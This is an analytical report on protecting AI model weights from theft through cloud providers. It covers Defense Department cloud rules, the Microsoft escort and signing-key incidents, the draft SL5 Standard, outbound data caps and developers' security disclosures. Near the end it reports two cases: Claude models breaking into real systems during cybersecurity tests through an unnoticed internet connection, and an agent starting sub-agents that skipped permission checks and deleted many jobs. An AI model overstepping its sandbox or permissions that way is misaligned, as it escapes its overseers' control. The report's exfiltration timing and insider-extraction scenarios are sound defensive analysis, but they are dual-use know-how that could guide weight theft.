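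The same arrangement might suit an AI developer that mainly fears foreign spies breaking into the provider's ordinary network, because a control plane sealed in with the cluster would remove their easiest route. It would help against the provider itself only to the extent that the provider's staff can't carry anything out.

### What a private developer could copy

DISA describes a smaller version of the arrangement that doesn't need a whole region. At Impact Levels 4 and 5, DISA can treat equipment in a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises", meaning that the military's protected perimeter extends around it. The equipment and everything that manages it must serve only the military. The equipment is kept in a separate room, a cage or at least locked cabinets, with controlled entry and cameras outside. DISA strongly recommends that the military run its own cameras and motion detectors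 inside.

Administrators work from a dedicated network, either at workstations on it or through dedicated virtual desktops. The equipment loses its special status if anyone connects it to a management network that the provider uses for other customers. A private developer could require nearly all of this in a contract for a dedicated cluster. It might also ask for more, such as a one-way link for incoming files and a hardware cap on outgoing data.

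The developer couldn't copy the legal safeguards as easily. A company can check its contractors' references and criminal records, but it can't order a government background investigation or grant a security clearance. People who leak classified information also risk prosecution under secrecy laws. Stealing trade secrets is a crime too, but the owner has to discover the theft and show that the information qualified for protection.

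Accreditation would be just as hard to obtain. For Level 6, a government body has to sponsor the cloud service and an independent assessor has to examine it. DISA then reviews the result together with the agency that oversees security at defence contractors. The provider can't complete this process without a government contract, because it needs one to get its buildings cleared. DISA concludes that such a service isn't really "commercially available", even if it closely resembles a commercial one.

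The new offer to contractors doesn't give most AI developers access to the Secret region. An AI company with the right clearances could bring classified work there, but the weights of an ordinary commercial model are not classified. The government would first have to make them part of a classified programme, and would then have some control over who could use them.

Agencies also share a lot of infrastructure that a developer would have to build itself. SIPRNet already links secure sites, and DISA runs the system that issues SIPRNet login tokens. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), an agency that puts a system in a Level 6 cloud requests a connection through the same process as for any other Secret system. A developer would need its own secure offices, network and approval staff before its engineers could start work.

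Of the conditions that support classified regions, buying power is the one large developers come closest to meeting. AWS built the first Top Secret region for a contract reportedly worth $600 million, while OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. Spending on that scale should be enough to pay for a separate control plane.

The government has more influence over providers than its spending suggests, because it can set rules that every provider must meet before competing for its work. That influence extends only to services built for the government. For shared commercial clouds, DISA concedes that it "cannot dictate how a CSP [cloud service provider] architects its commercial service offerings" and only recommends keeping management traffic separate. A developer that rents part of a provider's standard fleet has even less influence over the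 fleet's design.

According to the security assessor Schellman, current rules also give the Defense Department the right to run penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, on Level 6 clouds. A developer spending billions could try to negotiate the same right, along with the physical access that ordinary EC2 customers waive, and would learn more from using them than from rereading the provider's design documents.

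## Incidents involving provider control planes

The US Defense Department sets rules on who its cloud providers may have work on its systems, but for nearly a decade its top officials did not know who was maintaining some of those systems.

### Digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Department of Defense's cloud. The systems held information at Impact Levels 4 and 5, just below classified, which the department's rules barred foreigners from accessing. Microsoft had worked around the rule with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who met the foreign engineers in online calls, received their commands and entered them into the government system.

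ProPublica interviewed several people who had helped set up the system and an escort who still worked in it. The escort's employer had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. It had advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system agreed that escorts would not recognise a harmful program with a harmless name, but thought such a program could do only limited damage.

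This matters to a tenant who plans to bring the provider's engineers in under escort so that logs and memory dumps don't have to leave. The escort inspects what crosses the boundary, as a data guard would, and an escort who can't understand the engineers' commands will let nearly all of them through. People involved in the work told ProPublica that information also moved outward, with the foreign engineers learning details about the federal cloud.

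Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that a separate internal review checked requests. ProPublica did not report any attack through an escort, and acknowledged that one would be hard to know about. Its reporting is therefore good evidence that the control was weak, but not that a theft occurred.

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department in 2025. The plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. DISA, the agency that reviews such plans, had struggled to find anyone on its staff who had heard of digital escorts.

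Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems in July 2025. In August the Pentagon sent it a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit, according to ProPublica. A law signed that December bans people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month how the investigation and audit were going. Microsoft had also confirmed to ProPublica that it used similar escorts in a cloud for other parts of the federal government.

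The Pentagon's September 2025 rules would be useful in a tenant's contract. As ProPublica describes them, escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted and record the commands. A tenant could go further and supply the escorts itself. Its engineers would understand more than the escorts ProPublica described, though probably less than the people who built the provider's software.

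Even formal reviewers can fail to get a full explanation of a provider's security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft went years without fully explaining how one of its government cloud products protects data as it moves between servers. Reviewers at FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, complained in 2024 about the lack of detailed security documents, but FedRAMP still approved the product.

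### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could forge tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The most thorough account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation. It found that the key, combined with a separate flaw, could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

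Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company had been replacing keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had not yet automated the work, and nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active, so the key still worked two years after its planned retirement.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual entries. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so when it asked for records of what the intruders had done, Microsoft could start the extra logging but had never collected the earlier entries. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had got in on 21 June, but later records showed that they had got in on 6 June.

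Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but nine months after the discovery it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a post giving what it called the most probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence that the key had been where that explanation required it to be, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other large providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

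Microsoft was confident that the intruders had used the key only for email, but the Board reports that the key could also have given them access to other applications that trusted it. Azure's management commands also depend on signed tokens, so someone who stole the right key might do as much damage there as an attacker using the Entra ID flaw found in 2025.

A tenant could limit the damage by running its own identity service, although this would not protect the provider's internal commands. The Board also recommends that providers limit what each key can sign for, in some cases to a single customer. A developer renting a dedicated cluster could ask for such a limit, so that a key stolen elsewhere in the provider's business would not work on its machines.

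The tenant also needs to keep its own logs for a long time. Microsoft based its published start date for the intrusion on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. At 1 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to leave, and a 30-day log would cover less than a third of that period. The 2023 intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which is long enough to send out a terabyte at 2.2 Mbit/s.

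The Board also noted a second intrusion at Microsoft, which was outside the scope of its review. Microsoft disclosed in early 2024 that a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had accessed some of the company's source code and internal systems.

### Breaches in late 2026

The reported case closest to an attack on model weights through a cloud provider involves Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company told customers about a second breach on 9 November.

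Criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, then used that provider to reach the machines and run their own program, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). They obtained internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data".

Fireworks' own security did not prevent this, because the intruders came in through its provider, a route that a tenant's boundary is supposed to close. Fireworks did not name the provider or say which of the provider's systems the criminals used, so it is unclear whether they controlled the provider's control plane or only an account on it. "AI-related data" could include model weights, but Fireworks did not mention any. Most of this account comes from Fireworks, which hired Unit 42, an investigation team at the security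 company Palo Alto Networks, after the first breach.

Other reports from the same weeks give too little detail to use as evidence. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list breaches at the US Air Force's Cloud One and at the AI company Lightning AI, but do not explain what happened at either.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS accidentally tested how well its servers run without some of the services that manage them. An error in its automation deleted the network addresses of its DynamoDB database in the Northern Virginia region. Many of AWS's own systems store information in DynamoDB, including the one that manages EC2's physical servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the failure spread:

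| Function in the region | During the outage |
|---|---|
| EC2 virtual machines already running | Stayed healthy |
| Starting new virtual machines | Failed or was unreliable for about 14 hours |
| Signing in to the management website as an ordinary user | Often failed for about an hour and a half |
| Issuing temporary credentials | Suffered errors in two periods of about an hour and a half each |
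| Opening or viewing support cases | Unavailable for almost three hours |
| Load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Some dropped healthy machines over more than eight hours |

The management system normally checks the state of each physical server every few minutes. These checks began to fail just before midnight, and AWS did not restore contact with every server until 5:28 a.m. Virtual machines on the affected servers kept running. A running machine can therefore go for hours without this exchange with the control plane, which supports what AWS documents about how Outposts behaves offline.

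A cluster of 10,000 servers that loses about nine a day would have lost around five in 14 hours, so a few spare servers that were already running would have been enough. Jobs that needed fresh temporary credentials to read their training data might have stopped, even though their servers were healthy.

Some dependencies were hard to predict from AWS's documents. AWS's guidance on control-plane failures assumes that existing users can still log in, but in October many could not, because the sign-in system needed DynamoDB. Customers of Redshift, another AWS database, had trouble in every region for more than an hour because a defect made Redshift contact the identity system in Virginia when certain users ran a query. The provider may not know about all such dependencies, which is another reason to disconnect a cluster in a trial first.

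The account comes from AWS, which has an interest in reporting that running machines were unaffected, but failures would have been hard to hide because customers would have noticed them. The outage lasted hours, while a training run can last months, and the management path to the servers stayed physically in place. The outage is therefore good evidence that computing can continue without some shared services, but it provides no evidence about whether data could leave.

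### An open connection that nobody noticed

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection until a review in July. That review missed the earliest incident, which happened in January.

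An extra connection doesn't cause an error that someone would report, as a missing one usually does, so a tenant can believe for months that a cluster is isolated when it isn't. Microsoft's old signing key similarly went unnoticed because it did no visible harm until someone used it.

A tenant can guard against this by running a program inside the cluster that regularly tries to reach an outside server and raises an alarm if it succeeds. It should try DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections, since AWS's sandbox leaked DNS lookups. The program can test only the routes its developers thought of, and it can't test the provider's management path from the tenant's side.

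### Why a missing report proves little

Nobody appears to have publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights through a cloud provider's control plane. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear about one. If n thefts have happened and each has an independent probability p of becoming public, the chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 50% of thefts became public, the chance that ten thefts all stayed secret would be about 0.1%. If 10% became public, that chance would be about 35%.

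The signing-key case suggests that p could be low. Few if any of the other victims had the log that exposed the intrusion, and Microsoft had to identify most of them. A developer that discovers a theft may have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that providers do not always disclose flaws they find in their own clouds if customers have nothing to fix.

Outages are much harder to hide. AWS publishes summaries of its major ones, and journalists rank them every year. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, with attacks playing a smaller part. Because the ranking covers only outages, it provides little evidence of how often someone quietly copies data from a cloud.

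Public cases also tend to involve whichever company gets the most scrutiny. Microsoft was involved in both the escort and signing-key cases, and the Board found that its controls in 2023 were weaker than its competitors'. But AWS and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica investigated digital escorts, and Oracle did not respond, so it is unclear whether they used similar arrangements.

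None of the reported intrusions is known to have involved breaking a hypervisor or tapping a server's memory, the subjects of much of the published research. Stealing a key or compromising a supplier may be easier. Attacks on hardware may also have happened but left less evidence.

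## Security standards and what AI developers disclose

Few thefts of model weights would become public, so developers have to plan partly from expert judgement about what an attacker could do. In a 2024 study, RAND identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined a scale of five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | RAND's example |
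|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

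A cloud provider, with its large security team, mostly helps protect a tenant against criminal groups. Against an attacker at level 5, the provider can also become a route of attack. Such an attacker has access that a state has built up over decades, so it might recruit one of the provider's engineers or, in its own country, give the company orders.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, hosts a task force on how to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the institute, places current best practice at AI companies below SL5 and predicts that, on the present path, developers will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

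### The SL5 Standard

The task force published version 0.1 of its SL5 Standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They wrote it as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, and plan to base later versions on the Defense Department's rules for Impact Level 6.

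A developer would build, train and internally use its most capable models on an air-gapped "SL5 Network" with no external connections. The network can cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. But if both devices use the same algorithm, a mathematical weakness of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be secured against a capable state.

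The Weight Enclaves are isolated segments of this network that contain every machine with direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen there. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

This would severely restrict researchers, who usually change their code many times a day. The draft eases the restriction by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves. For example, if a protected model writes code for an experiment, the model runs in an enclave, but the code runs on a confined machine elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

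Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

Incoming data also goes through a checkpoint, a physically separate staging area where it stays until automated screening clears it. People review what the screening flags. This process is meant to catch poisoned training data and text written to manipulate a model, which a diode that only lets data in would not block. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when it is prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

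### A cap on outgoing data

Prompts and code enter a Weight Enclave and answers leave it, so its boundary is not strictly one-way. NIST's catalogue includes a control for hardware that enforces one-way flow, but Thiergart and colleagues do not select it in version 0.1. They instead require hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that the weights would take too long to steal even if nobody noticed the attempt.

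They leave the limit open, to be set according to the size of the model and the threat. A limit low enough to protect the weights may be too low for the enclave's work. If an enclave produced a million tokens a second for automated research, at two bytes each, its outgoing link would need 16 Mbit/s. By the earlier calculation, a thief with full use of that link could take a terabyte in about six days.

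The draft suggests reducing the output before it leaves the enclave. Software there could remove the long passages of reasoning that models often write before an answer. If reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, the link needs only 1.6 Mbit/s and the theft takes 58 days. The enclave could also send out summaries of results, or an experiment plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

Anything too large for the capped link has to leave on encrypted physical media. This is a problem for training across several sites, which have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to each weight. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, so a cap that stops the weights from leaving would also stop the gradients. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of carrying gradients between sites on physical media once a day,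 for one kind of training, but they call it speculative.

One such delivery a day moves as much data as a continuous 185 Mbit/s line. The people who load, carry and unload the media therefore matter as much as the network cap. The draft requires two people to approve operations on weights, and at least one of them must be from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

A cap has a practical advantage over inspection, because the device only has to count bits. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts such limits, which use only the amount and rate of communication, with network taps, which usually collect its content and may involve rerunning the work on another cluster to check it. A tenant could let an outside auditor test the counting device without revealing any prompts or answers.

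The underlying NIST control also calls for exfiltration tests, in which defenders try to get data out. The draft lets each developer decide how often to run them. These tests would be especially useful for finding ways around the cap.

### Buildings and staff

The SL5 Network is allowed only in "Red Zones", secure rooms built to the standards the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Their walls block radio signals, and filters on the power supply prevent information from leaking through electricity use, as Lampson's argument would predict. Racks that process protected models also need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

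Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Someone at that level must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, and log what they do. This is stricter than the digital escorts Microsoft used, although the draft's escort rule does not require escorts to understand the technician's work.

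Applicants at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the applicant and verified references. The developer repeats the screening every 13 months at the highest level and every 18 months at the lowest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state, and raise the possibility of government help.

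They have similar doubts about the buildings. The developer's own security chief would certify a Red Zone, while a government body accredits the equivalent government room. A security chief under pressure to start a training run has a reason to be lenient.

### What the draft implies for a hyperscaler

The draft's rules on suppliers mostly concern hardware. A developer must keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, pass its requirements on to subcontractors and avoid depending on a single source where it can. NIST's catalogue has separate controls for externally run services and remote maintenance, but version 0.1 of the draft adds nothing to either, so it has no rule written for a hyperscaler that operates the whole cluster.

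This gap does not give hyperscalers an exemption, because the draft is a partial one and later versions will add existing government requirements. Several of its other rules already apply to a cloud operator:

- Any system with network access to protected information must be inside a Red Zone. A control plane that can reach the servers holding the weights is such a system, so a provider could not run them from its regional control plane.
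- NIST's notes on controlling information flows, which the draft reproduces, extend to control-plane traffic such as routing and DNS.
- Code with direct access to the weights needs testing and signing before it runs in an enclave. This would seem to cover a provider's hypervisor, so the provider could no longer replace it at will during a training run.
- The provider's technicians would need the highest sensitivity level or a constant escort.

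A hyperscaler could in principle meet these rules by installing a local control plane in the Red Zone and having the developer vet its operators. The result would be much more like a classified region than a rented GPU cluster. The developer would also have to accept the provider's staff as being among the most trusted people on the site.

Hyperscalers appear to have had little public part in the draft. Its unfinished acknowledgements name security leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and the data centre company Fluidstack. They include several former Google security staff but nobody listed as a current employee of AWS, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Some current employees of those companies may have contributed but not wanted to be named. The people who are named do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

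The draft is evidence of what a group of well-placed specialists thinks level 5 would take. Nobody has announced a cluster that meets that level. The draft's timetable may also be too slow for the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which is a company close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could do this as soon as early 2027.

### Who holds the clusters

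Developers get computing in several ways, and each gives a different company control of the machines.

| Arrangement | Example | What is public about the control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud region | Claude models served through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure | Each provider runs its own |
| Single-tenant campus run by a hyperscaler | Project Rainier, which AWS built for Anthropic and opened in October 2025 | AWS runs the machines; whether they have a separate control plane is unclear |
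| Specialist lessor | CoreWeave, which rents GPU clusters to OpenAI | CoreWeave runs it, partly on a separate processor in each server |
| Developer-owned site | Colossus, which xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 | Presumably xAI; it has published little about it |

Hardware dedicated to one customer can still depend on the cloud provider's control plane. An AWS Outpost, for example, serves a single customer but is managed from a distant AWS Region. Project Rainier gives Anthropic a very large amount of hardware that it doesn't have to share with other customers, but AWS has not published enough to show whether Rainier could run without a link to a Region.

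Specialist lessors often rent bare-metal servers without a hypervisor. CoreWeave's control software runs on a network card with its own processor, much as AWS's does on the Nitro Cards. The tenant controls the main processor, but the lessor still controls a computer inside the server. Less information is public about that computer than about Nitro.

Some sites involve even more companies. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle supplies the cloud and OpenAI uses the machines. A tenant there would need promises from both the company that controls the cables and the company that controls the servers.

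Anthropic is moving toward more direct control of its infrastructure. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. Anthropic (2026) added goals for physical and platform security to its safety roadmap in October 2026 because its own data centres and its use of bare-metal servers were growing. It has not said publicly who will run the control planes at the new sites.

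### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has published more about its boundary than most developers have. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, a set of safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The security safeguards included limits, which Anthropic called "preliminary", on how fast data could leave the environments that hold model weights.

Besides slowing thieves down, setting the limits made staff find out what was leaving and why. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into its systems would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

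The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic described them as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. That is a much weaker claim than saying they prevent theft. Anthropic has not published the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It is also unclear whether a physical device enforces the limit, as the SL5 Standard requires, or whether the limit covers the provider's management path.

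Some of Anthropic's other controls clearly depend on its cloud providers. The company uses the providers' policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, and it requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. These are sensible defences against a thief with stolen credentials, but a flaw in a provider's identity system, like the one a researcher found in Entra ID, might let an attacker bypass them.

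Anthropic deals with cloud providers mainly by setting security requirements for them. Under ASL-3, outside companies that host its models must have controls equivalent to its own, such as audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. Anthropic also lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the threats it considered.

ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate espionage, but an outside critic's essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a competent team inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract the weights from a server if an executive ordered it to. The team would have almost unlimited physical access, and could alter access logs or redirect a new server's traffic to a different machine.

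The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks make the physical part of this argument more convincing. All three companies would also have something to gain, because they develop AI models themselves. But such a team would need several people who all kept quiet, and the critic describes a scenario without evidence that anyone has tried it.

Part of the dispute is about whether a cloud provider's engineers count as insiders. ASL-3 is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. If the provider's engineers count as insiders, this exclusion might apply to many of them. If they don't, Anthropic's claim to resist corporate espionage covers some people who can open the servers.

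According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the original report, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of attacks, and believes no frontier developer can. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as more of its computing comes from providers whose security varies in quality.

The same document lists the outgoing limits among ten security controls, but Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. This may deny attackers useful information, but it also keeps readers from knowing whether the limits have important exceptions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but objects that it still takes only ASL-3 precautions even though the theft of its unreleased "Model 2" would be extremely bad.

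### Anthropic's attempt at isolation

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of starting ambitious security research by April. *Previous goals* (2026) lists the candidates, including a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing at every stage of developing a model. Anthropic chose two other projects. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few restricted remote connections. The other was a way to prove which set of weights had produced an output.

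Its view of isolation has changed since then. In May it postponed the first phase of the mock-up to work on more ordinary improvements, and reported that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun using some of the necessary controls. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

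The October update is the best public evidence that a frontier developer is working seriously on an air gap, but it describes a prototype. Anthropic spent most of its effort on how people would work inside the boundary and little on physical security to match. It has not published how much productivity it lost. Its stated plan is to isolate systems that run models, which still have to send answers out. The plan does not commit Anthropic to isolating a full training cluster.

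The project on outputs could help with the remaining channel. Anthropic's prototype checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect an attacker who has altered a model. Rinberg and colleagues used a related check to limit how much stolen data a compromised server could hide in its answers. If Anthropic extended its system in that way, it could reduce how much stolen data a thief could send over the capped link without reducing the link's capacity for researchers.

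### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI called for stronger isolation before Anthropic did. In May 2024 it proposed that AI systems should be able to work disconnected from untrusted networks, including the internet. It also called for tenant isolation strong enough that technical or operational weaknesses at the infrastructure provider could not compromise the tenant's work. This is close to the boundary a cloud tenant would want. At the time, OpenAI presented it as something the industry still had to develop.

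A month later, OpenAI described a more conventional setup. Its research systems ran on Azure, relied on Microsoft's Entra ID for identity, and blocked outgoing connections except to approved destinations. They reached the storage that held OpenAI's model weights through private links. These are good tenant controls, but Microsoft's software enforced many of them. The Entra ID flaw found in 2025 shows how much they depend on that software, although there is no sign that anyone used the flaw against OpenAI.

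In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and required explicit approval for internet connections. Thiergart and colleagues also thank OpenAI's security chief. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any provider gave it the isolation guarantee it asked for in 2024.

Google designs the chips, owns the data centres and runs the control plane it uses to train Gemini, so it doesn't have to protect the weights from an outside provider. It still has to protect them from its own engineers and from anyone who has broken into its management systems. Google can change any layer to do this, whereas a tenant would have to ask its provider. But Google has published little about how it limits the data that leaves its training clusters, so outsiders can't judge how well it has used this advantage.

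In its published 2025 safety framework, Google recommended protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues give almost the same situation as the main reason for SL5. The two groups therefore disagree about whether to plan for the most determined state attack, and SL5 would be far harder than SL4 to combine with an ordinary cloud.

### Renting or owning

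The first argument for staying with a hyperscaler is the size of its security staff. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Microsoft said in 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security programme. A large staff doesn't guarantee good security, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key shows, but no AI developer could quickly assemble a team able to design something like Nitro.

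Hyperscalers can also provide machines sooner, and some of the best chips are available mainly through their clouds. A developer that wants to use AWS's Trainium, for example, largely has to accept AWS as the operator. Building an SL5 site would take years of planning. Ordinary sites can be built much faster (xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days), but a fast build leaves little time to inspect hardware or shield rooms.

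A developer that owns its site can check every cable, decide who enters, choose the firmware and keep the control plane inside the boundary, which a tenant usually can't do. It can also install a hardware cap or a diode without depending on the provider it is trying to shut out. These are large advantages against a dishonest provider or a state that works through one, but they help against foreign hackers only if the developer runs the site at least as well as a hyperscaler would.

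According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring any of them. Staff found out only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. A developer that replaces its provider's control plane with its own becomes responsible for preventing such failures at every layer.

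Bare-metal rental is probably the easiest compromise for a developer to adopt soon. The tenant removes the hypervisor and can negotiate over cables, escorts and updates, while the lessor still arranges the power supply and replaces broken parts. Smaller lessors may accept such terms more readily than a hyperscaler because a single AI developer can be a large part of their business. These lessors may also have weaker security, and Anthropic complains of this unevenness.

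Where the finished model goes limits the benefit of any of these choices. Anthropic serves its main models through three hyperscalers as well as directly, and each needs the weights. If copies sit in n places and each has an independent chance p of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If copies of a model are kept in four places, each with an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 19%. Perfectly sealing the training site would reduce this only to about 14% if the other three copies stayed where they were. Owning the site is therefore most valuable for models that a developer has not released or never intends to release.
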